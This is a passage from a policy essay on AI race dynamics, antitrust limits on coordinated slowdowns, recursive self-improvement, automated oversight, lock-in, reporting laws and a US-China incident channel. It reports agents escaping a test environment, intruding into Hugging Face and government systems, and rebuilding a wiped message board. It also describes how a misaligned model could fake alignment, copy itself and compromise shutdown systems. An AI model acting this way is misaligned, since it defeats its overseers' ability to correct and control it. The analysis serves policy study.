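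A good purpose may not be much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so it refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety.

The first lawsuit came on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through their leaders' public statements on 12 September, and that this reduced the value of the subscriptions. They don't object to a company deciding by itself to slow down, or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation,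 according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that there was an agreement. Public praise for an essay falls short of a deal to limit output, and Musk's remark that research would probably not slow is evidence against such a deal. But the plaintiffs raise a real problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company can lawfully slow down alone, but it loses by doing so. It would gain from an enforceable agreement to slow down together, but that agreement may be unlawful. To customers, it looks like any other cartel that limits supply.

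Amodei foresaw the difficulty and asked the government to mediate talks between laboratories or "at least enable" them. AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability. A Law360 headline reads *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin making its work more trustworthy. He seems to be right about embedded evaluators, because each company can admit them on its own without promising its rivals to produce less. This is probably why Amodei's proposal for evaluators progressed within weeks while democratic coordination did not.

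An exemption could be much narrower than the one the companies asked for. It could cover common tests, sharing information about safety incidents, and temporary pauses when an independent body finds a specified danger, while leaving prices, customers and release dates to competition. Government approval of each agreement would also provide an enforcer, which a private pact would lack.

### A stop that someone can use

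Rosenbacke and colleagues propose to start with less. In their definition, control requires someone who is able to notice serious trouble, contest a decision, halt the system and undo what was done, and who stands to lose something by not acting. Outsiders at most laboratories can currently ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. The proposal has three measures:

- a named person for every consequential decision, on a record that also shows who challenged it beforehand and whether anyone could still undo it
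- a supervisor from outside with the authority to stop the work
- two published figures, for how long the company takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it

The proposal begins with publication alone, which one laboratory could start next week without anybody's agreement. A contract would later give an outside supervisor the power to stop the work, and a law would eventually make the arrangement binding. The proposal's comparison of fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to the trading halts that stock exchanges impose when prices move too fast, found that almost all began as one rule adopted by one party. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because such a collection is less likely to include rules that one party adopted and then quietly abandoned.

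Publishing this kind of information does little to weaken a company's position in the race, because it reveals who makes decisions and not how capable the models are. For the same reason, it does little to slow the race. It would be useful after an accident, when the company could no longer claim that nobody had known or decided. OpenAI's September pause meets the proposal only in part. The company did stop, and the pause had dates and a length. But neither The Straits Times nor The Tribune names anyone who ordered the pause or decided to end it, and the evaluators who might have challenged the decision had no power over it.

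A rule that lets any one supervisor stop the work can, like any veto, block good projects along with bad ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite rocket launches, where a single "no-go" from any station holds the rocket. Launch controllers can accept this because a held rocket can fly the next day. The same reasoning supports letting an outsider impose a short pause, which does little harm if it proves unnecessary, and requiring broader agreement for a long one.

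### Whom a slowdown would serve

Many critics suspect that the companies want safety rules to protect their business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, called the antitrust exemption a pretext for a cartel, according to Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. The state newspaper China Daily compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

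More measured critics accept that the companies are sincere about safety but doubt their proposed remedy. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many in the industry sincerely hold their views on safety, but that governments should not let the companies form "a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, found the timing suspicious because the calls for pacing came as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American prices. She thinks the companies have both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety".

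Mixed motives don't reduce the danger, and OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face. But motives matter when designing a remedy, because some measures would burden the leading companies while others would benefit them. Embedded evaluators cost a leading company money, reduce its secrecy and expose it to embarrassment. A licensing system with high fixed costs would hurt a small newcomer far more than Anthropic, and a limit on everyone's rate of progress would preserve the current ranking, in which Anthropic is near the top.

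The suspicion fits a purely American slowdown less well. If the leading closed models stopped improving while Chinese developers kept working, their lead of four to seven months would disappear in about that time, which would help the competitors the companies fear. Amodei's plan avoids this by combining the slowdown with continued export controls on chips, which would slow Chinese developers too. This would protect both the public and Anthropic's market position, so critics have good reason to insist that someone other than the leading companies set the pace of development.

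## Letting AI systems build their successors

A developer can use an unreleased model in its own research to write code, run experiments and suggest changes to the next model. Nobody outside the company has to agree. The work runs on computers the company owns or rents and needs no customer or published file, so outsiders can't stop it by blocking a sale or a download. They may not even know it has begun. Inside the company, the change can happen through a series of small decisions, each giving the model one more task.

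The company can also stop, as OpenAI did for eleven days in September 2026, so automated research is at first one of the easier deployments to reverse. It could become harder to reverse over time. A developer whose research speeds up may gain a lead that its rivals cannot close. Its staff may come to rely on systems that they no longer understand well enough to repair or replace. Whoever controls the resulting models may even become powerful enough to block any attempt at correction. These outcomes are more likely if each model greatly speeds up work on the next.

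### The feedback loop

Many people call this process recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what counts. According to a note from METR (2026), some use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to later improvements, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to keep growth accelerating, or for research that runs without people.

Technologies often help people develop their successors, but the effect is usually unremarkable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier released in 1959. It saved Xerox's own employees time, which surely helped them develop the next photocopier, but the effect died out almost immediately. For progress to sustain itself, each improvement has to lead to another at least as large.

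Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this idea into a condition that researchers could measure. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. Their answer depends on algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers find ways to train an equally capable model with less computing power. In simplified notation, it comes down to three numbers:

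- r, the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises for each 1% of extra research effort
- c, the response of a model's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index to a proportional rise in efficiency
- e, the proportional rise in research effort when the company's best model gains one point on that index

Progress accelerates by itself if r × c × e is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set c at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. So e must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. If a model one point better makes research 15% more productive, algorithms become about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly another point, and the cycle repeats with about the same gain each time.

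### What the companies report

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude worked at AL4 for 26% of the research in August, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4 the model does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at AL3 or higher for more than 90% of the research. At AL3 it does large portions of a task under close direction. Anthropic did not find AL5 in any area it measured.

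These figures describe how people and models divide the work, not how fast it goes. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks yet save little time if people spent hours checking the results. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, which it says its own models rated. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that the company thinks other developers could produce the same measure, with a third party to validate it.

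Anthropic has made more cautious claims about speed. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues also cite some evidence about judgment, from an Anthropic comparison of the research decisions made by its staff and by Claude. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for models from 2025.

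OpenAI uses different measures. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI's data also show 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight-hour shift by a researcher, according to an investor's blog post, *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* (2026). One agent running around the clock completes three eight-hour workdays every day, so this figure is less impressive than it sounds.

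An outside test produced weaker results. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had produced a 33-fold speedup. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each further 1% speedup. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it, and The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. Most of the easy gains had already been made, so the test shows more about finding the last few per cent than about research as a whole.

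### Whether progress sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably too weak at present. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, short of the 15% that the model requires. A one-point improvement would then lead to a further gain of about 0.56 points, then 0.31, and so on, for a total of little more than two points.

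Self-assessed gains tend to be too high, and Cunningham and colleagues think this one very likely is. If research became only twice as fast over the same 16 points, the gain would be about 4% per point. The threshold is uncertain too. They list an estimate by Ho, of Epoch AI, that efficiency improves tenfold each year when every part of training is counted. Using that figure instead of threefold would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But the share of OpenAI's research computing power used by its internal coding agents grew 100-fold within six months. If total research effort has grown faster than the model assumes, the return on it is lower and the threshold higher. The gap between the estimated gain of 9% and the threshold of 15% is therefore only a weak reason to doubt that the loop sustains itself today, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain to rise.

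Several bottlenecks could stop it from rising far enough. Ideas need testing, and by one estimate OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power on experiments in 2024 and 10% on final training runs. If the supply of chips did not grow, better ideas would have to wait to be tested. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed can at most double its speed. AI may therefore produce spurts of progress that end when it has exhausted the parts of the work it does well. Local political opposition could also slow growth in computing power. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

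Others put more weight on the record of software research, where doubling the effort has generally more than doubled performance. On that basis, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance that AI would drive accelerating progress in its own software. METR finds no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The speed of progress may not show in time whether AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections, which is above 1 when each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. The number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast while it remains below 1, for instance because companies are buying more chips. A regulator would therefore need to know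 what is driving progress inside a company. Cunningham and colleagues list the missing figures, which include the growth of algorithmic efficiency, how research spending is divided among people, data and computing power, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Developers could publish these without revealing how their models work.

### How a lead grows

Suppose two developers follow the same path, four months apart. If capability doubles every four months, the leader's models are always twice as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the same delay spans four doublings, so the leader's models are 16 times as capable, even though the follower still reaches each point four months after the leader. In general, the ratio of their capabilities is 2 to the power of the delay divided by the doubling time.

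MacAskill and Moorhouse show how a lead widens when growth keeps accelerating. In their example, an economy's size at time t is e^(t²), and one group is one unit of time ahead of another on the same curve. The leading group's economy is about 20 times as large as the other group's at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay constant.

Such an advantage may be temporary. The table below assumes that each developer's capability normally doubles every four months, but that research automation makes it double every month for six months. The leader enters this fast period at month 0, and the follower enters it at month 4, when it reaches the capability the leader had at month 0.

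| Month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 16 times |
| 6 | 128 | 8 | 16 times |
| 8 | 181 | 32 | about 6 times |
| 10 | 256 | 128 | 2 times |

After ten months the leader is again twice as capable as its rival, as it was at the start. Its lead becomes permanent only if it uses those months to gain something that the follower cannot get by reaching the same capabilities later. A longer period of fast progress would give it more time to do this.

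The arithmetic assumes that nobody steals or copies the leader's work and that both companies can get enough chips, data and electricity. If a stolen model or a leaked technique cut the delay from four months to one, the leader would be only twice as capable as the other company, even at the fastest rate of progress. The advantage will grow unless the delay shrinks as quickly as the doubling time. Secrecy makes that harder, because competitors can study and distil a developer's best model if it is for sale, but learn much less if the developer keeps it for internal research.

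A model that can complete tasks 16 times as long does not give its owner 16 times the income or military strength. Cunningham and colleagues think that, at first, an acceleration is more likely in work that computers can check automatically, such as programming and mathematics. A developer could then be far ahead in designing algorithms but have only an ordinary lead in medicine, manufacturing or politics. They still warn that small differences in technical skill between companies or states could become large differences in power.

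MacAskill and Moorhouse describe ways to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. A leader could buy up scarce minerals and the best sites for power generation before others recognise their value, file huge numbers of patents, or use its influence while it lasted to shape regulation in its favour. More drastically, in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) suggest that the first developer of superintelligence might automate almost the whole economy, build its own army and prevent anyone else from catching up. They call this speculative, and it depends on a fast, sustained acceleration confined to one project.

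They consider a private company the least likely to get that far, because its government starts with much greater physical power and can monitor or take control of the company. If the government runs the project, other countries could still threaten war or withhold parts that chip makers need. These checks work only if the government or the foreign rivals notice in time. In the table, the leader goes from twice to 16 times its rival's capability in four months. Anthropic and the EU needed longer than that to agree on access to Mythos.

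### Work that people no longer follow

A company can fail to keep up with its own AI systems even if it isn't ahead of any other company. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that each frontier developer's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, almost all of it AI. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026.

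No staff could watch that much activity directly. Anthropic runs every action through an automated monitor before the agent carries it out. In August the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person. That may be a sensible use of people's time, but human oversight then depends on automated systems selecting the transcripts that most need a person's attention.

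Reversal becomes harder as automated work accumulates. A company can return to an older model if it has kept the weights, and at first its engineers can still do the agents' work. After several generations, the agents may also have written the training code, the tests and the monitors, and the people who understood the earlier versions may have left or forgotten the details. If someone then discovered a serious flaw, the company would have to find out which generation introduced it to know how far back to go. A pause would also be more disruptive, since it would idle most of the company's research instead of one tool.

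A misaligned model would make the problem worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a capable system could pretend to share its developers' aims during training, and that by the time anyone found out, it might have copied itself and compromised the systems meant to shut it down. OpenAI's agents did a limited version of this when they rebuilt their message board after engineers had wiped it. A research agent has better opportunities than most because its job includes changing the next model. A company could still return to an earlier model if it kept old weights on disconnected machines and a team that can train and test models without AI help. These precautions would be expensive, and a company in a close race would be tempted to skip them.

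### Could AI make a regime permanent?

Lock-in is the most extreme way in which a decision about AI could become irreversible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, argue that advanced AI would make it possible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. MacAskill and Moorhouse draw on that work and describe technologies that could help a regime entrench itself. Together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

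1. A group gains control of AI systems that can do the work of officials, police and soldiers.
2. It no longer needs the cooperation of people who might refuse orders or change sides.
3. It stores its aims, and the AI systems trained to serve them, as digital files that it can copy without loss.
4. It regularly replaces the working systems with fresh copies of the originals, so that their loyalty doesn't drift.
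5. It uses its economic and military advantage to defeat rivals, suppress revolts and survive disasters.

The third step is the least controversial, because computers already correct errors by comparing copies. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1% chance of damage between checks. If the regime keeps three copies and trusts the majority, the chance that most copies are damaged is about 0.03%, and with five copies it is about 0.001%. Like the voting rules that counter the unilateralist's curse, this works only if the errors are independent, so one sabotaged update sent to every copy would defeat it.

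The first and second steps depend on technology that does not yet exist. Today even a dictator relies on supporters who can desert, and an automated army would remove that limit only if it obeyed reliably. No one has shown how to guarantee reliable obedience in systems more capable than the people who direct them. If the attempt failed, the regime might lose power to its own machines, whose rule could be just as permanent but would not preserve the regime's values.

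Critics can also attack the fourth step, because preserving a text does not settle what it means. Christian churches have copied the same scriptures for centuries and split over how to read them, and judges reach new conclusions from constitutions whose words have not changed. Defenders can answer that a regime would also preserve the reader, since an unchanged copy of the original AI system could rule on every new case. But that copy would face circumstances its makers never imagined, and a ruling that followed their instructions exactly might still surprise them.

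The usual objection to the whole argument is that institutions erode because founders die, their successors want different things, officials grow corrupt and neighbours become stronger. Defenders of the argument answer that most of these causes work through people, and AI systems need not age, tire or seek promotion. This answer is persuasive for a regime that has already handed everything to machines, but less so for the period before that, when people still have to agree on which values to fix and may quarrel or decide to keep the ability to change their minds.

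Outside competition is a separate obstacle to the fifth step. For their longest time spans, Finnveden and his co-authors require the holders of a large majority of the world's economic and military power to agree to establish the institution and let it defend itself. A single company that is 16 times ahead for two months is very far from meeting that condition. If rivals catch up, each might entrench its own regime at home, but none could protect itself from the others indefinitely.

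Lock-in therefore seems possible in principle, but it depends on several uncertain steps, and the early ones are the easiest to prevent. Long before a regime lasting a million years becomes a concern, a government can forbid an army that obeys one person, or a company can train its models to refuse to help with a coup. Even a fifty-year lock-in would be serious, because most of the people who lived under it would not live to see it end.

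### Laws that reach inside a company

A government can intervene early only if it knows what is happening and has the authority to act. Recent laws have done more to inform governments than to give them authority. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's RAISE Act follows it closely, and Illinois lawmakers considered a frontier AI bill, SB 315. In Europe, most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the AI Act.

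| Rule | What the developer has to report | Who could stop internal use |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework that covers internal use; summaries of internal risk assessments, normally every three months; critical safety incidents within 15 days | Nobody under this law, though the state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A similar framework; safety incidents within 72 hours | Nobody under this law, though fines can reach $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |
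| EU code of practice | Risk assessments and serious incidents, to the European Commission's AI Office | The developer itself, which promises to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable |

SB 53 covers automated research more directly than its general language suggests. A company's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which matters when nobody outside the company can see the work. But its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception counts only if it undermines the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If agents broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody, the incident might not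 meet either condition.

New York came closer to creating a power to stop developers. A bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden them to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. The ban would have had limited effect on AI systems building their successors, because the bill's definition of deployment excluded using a model to develop or train other models.

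The EU's code covers development as well as release, and includes a promise not to proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable, but the company that wants to proceed decides whether they are. The Commission can restrict or withdraw only models on the European market, and the AI Act exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. A developer that used its best model only to build the next one could therefore stay largely outside the Commission's authority.

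The strongest intervention so far relied on a law written for another purpose. The Commerce Department's June 2026 export order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it interfered with the company's internal use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Such an order can remove part of a research staff, but it does not stop American employees, or the agents they supervise, from continuing.

How well reporting deadlines work also depends on the speed of progress. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 70% between one quarterly summary and the next. If it doubles every month, it grows eightfold, and the state may learn about a model's risks after the company has already replaced it. At that rate, capability would grow by about 40% even within a 15-day deadline. Requiring companies to report before they start a new stage of automation would avoid this delay.

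## The United States and China: an incident channel and human control of weapons

Reporting laws such as California's help a government learn about companies on its own territory. They do little for a foreign government when an AI agent has entered its hospitals or power stations, and it may have only hours to decide whether this is an accident or an attack. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for such incidents. In November, according to the American Treasury secretary, their leaders also agreed that people must take part in military decisions made with AI. The channel is for dealing with the consequences of deployments and doesn't restrict what either country deploys. The military understanding would rule out one kind of deployment, a weapon that acts without a person's decision.

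### From Geneva to Washington

The two countries had tried to talk about AI before, when officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, following a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023. The White House (2024) listed an American delegation from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce, and a Chinese one from the foreign ministry, four other state bodies and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Brookings calls the meeting a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and diplomatic officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China also seemed to see the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

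The Geneva channel ended when the American president changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) reports that official talks stopped for more than two years, until Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart them. Economic officials took charge of the new talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks.

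Xi then visited Washington, and each government published its own account of the results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
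| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so an incident need not involve a system far more capable than people. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China took the American position seriously and respected its wording, according to 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The point is minor, but within a day the two governments had given different impressions of something their leaders had just discussed in person.

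The two countries differ more seriously over where the talks should lead. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, as writing that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". On 28 September China's foreign ministry repeated that it wants the United Nations at the centre of a global system for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

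### What came of the November talks

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi used the meeting to call for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Back in Washington, Trump announced that the two countries would adopt "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would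 apply.

So the leaders did discuss AI in November, and the promised exchange may have consisted only of that conversation. Neither KJZZ nor Global Times mentions a separate session of the Dialogue or an exchange of testing methods, although officials could have met without announcing it. China's foreign ministry mentioned an action plan for the whole relationship but gave no details or timetable, according to bdnews24's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

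### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an agent that an American company is testing escapes from its test environment, as OpenAI's did in July, and enters the network of a hospital in Shanghai. It copies files and disables a server, so surgeons have to postpone operations. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to an American data centre but can't tell whether the cause is a faulty test, a criminal or an intelligence service. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University warns that governments could easily mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation.

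The American government can explain an incident only if it knows what happened. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to work out that its own agents had probably carried it out. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. California's law might not require a report if none of the hospital's patients were harmed.

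The companies that signed September's White House accord have since promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of December and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik on a White House statement. They also promised to publish a timetable for controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter. Sputnik lists no pledge to tell the government when those controls fail.

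Once officials in Washington learn of the intrusion, they have to decide whether it is serious enough to report to Beijing. Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to a website or other internet resource in either country is a likely trigger. Washington would then warn Beijing as soon as it learned that the agent was inside the hospital's systems. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, which could mean waiting until the server fails. A low threshold gives earlier warnings but many more of them. OpenAI alone had notified over 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by late October, and if governments sent each other that many warnings, officials could miss the urgent ones.

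The channel also needs people to send and read the messages. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng set up the dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but neither is likely to monitor server alerts around the clock. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson of Brookings adds that an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach the two leaders. The channel therefore needs a technical desk that is always open and can reach both leaders quickly. Neither government has said who will staff it. The channel is also currently part of the trade talks, so a tariff dispute that interrupts them could disrupt it too.

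To help the hospital, the American message would have to include when the agent got in, which servers it used, what it was trying to do and whether the company had stopped it. The same details could reveal an unknown software flaw or the abilities of an unreleased model. A company that expected its Chinese competitors to learn them would tell its own government as little as possible. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information, and the September texts contain no rules for protecting it.

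China would still have to believe the message. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A spy agency caught in the hospital's network could send the same apology as a company that had made a mistake. The American explanation would be more credible if it arrived before China complained and if the traffic stopped at the exact minute given in the message.

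The reverse case is harder if the agent runs on published weights. An unknown person could rent servers in a third country, run Moonshot's Kimi K3 on them and attack a hospital in Ohio. Moonshot could not see the attack, so it would have nothing to report even if Chinese developers were required to report incidents. Neither government has said whether responsibility would lie with the country where the model was developed, the one where the servers are or the one where the user lives. Other countries are not part of the channel, although OpenAI's agents reached government systems in Australia and Canada.

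### The hotline and the agreement on nuclear accidents

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the channel with the "red telephone" of the Cold War. That hotline was a pair of teleprinters. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on it in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, during which messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. They specified the equipment and the cable route, and operators tested the line every hour. During the Six-Day War of 1967, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards a damaged American ship, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war.

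The 1963 hotline agreement left the leaders to decide when to use the line. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed another agreement that set out specific duties. Each promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each would immediately notify the other of an unexplained incident that might detonate a weapon and create a risk of war, and would try to make the weapon harmless. They would also report unidentified objects on their missile warning systems and give advance notice of test launches that would go beyond their borders toward the other country.

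The American and Chinese governments have not yet published any equivalent of the practical arrangements of 1963 or the list of events of 1971. They could adopt advance notice, for instance by telling each other before a company runs a large test of hacking agents. But in 1971 each government owned the weapons it had to report on. With AI, companies hold most of the evidence, and an intrusion can go unnoticed for weeks. A channel also works only if both sides are willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

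Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House study, argue that governments should prepare now for what they would do after an AI crisis. They consider binding agreements close to impossible at present, because the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry by treaty and China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training. They think a disaster could change this, as Chernobyl did for nuclear safety and the financial crisis of 2007–08 did for banking. Their proposals for that moment include:

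- diplomatic back-channels, and networks of experts who already know their counterparts
- conditions, fixed in advance, that trigger a government's crisis powers
- a formal role in crisis response for AI safety institutes
- trusted ways for companies to share information with governments
- shutdown procedures for models, and draft agreements with red lines that states could adopt quickly

Case studies by Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that countries respond best when they can use institutions they already have, which is a reason to build the incident channel even before there is much to report through it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking early. There is less reason to expect a crisis to produce agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that crises have not reliably led to good governance,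 and Chernobyl and the financial crisis did not begin with one great power appearing to attack another. If Chinese officials believed that the Shanghai intrusion was deliberate, the talks could end.

### Weapons that act without a person

Bessent described the military understanding on CNBC on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions: that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation" should begin without a person being involved. The second version is narrower and would let software choose every target once a person had approved the operation.

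No written statement from the talks included the understanding, according to VOA. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports, however, that Trump, Xi and Russia's President Putin joined a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement is narrower than the understanding Bessent described, since it leaves out drones, missile defence and cyberattacks, but it is better documented because both governments included it in their written summaries, while the understanding rests on Bessent's recollection.

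Both armed forces have reasons to automate. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that the Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones, and that two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgment in the American military have not passed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

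A state can automate its weapons without asking anyone, and it may never tell the people most at risk, who live in other countries. It can restore human control at any time before the system acts, but it cannot recall a ballistic missile after launch.

Automation is especially tempting for a state that fears a first strike. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents and much less from a submarine near the coast. If the strike killed the state's leaders or cut their communications, they might be unable to order a reply, and a rival that expected this would have more reason to attack. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on the order to launch if contact with its commanders was lost, although it reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker.

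Suppose that each of two states faces a 2% chance per year of a surprise attack by the other. If a state automates its retaliation, that chance falls to 0.5%, because the rival no longer expects to escape a reply. But each automated system also has a 1% chance per year of starting a war by mistake, which would ruin both states. Adding these chances gives each state's approximate risk of ruin:

| Yearly risk to a state | Rival keeps people in control | Rival automates |
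|---|---|---|
| It keeps people in control | 2% | 3% |
| It automates | 1.5% | 2.5% |

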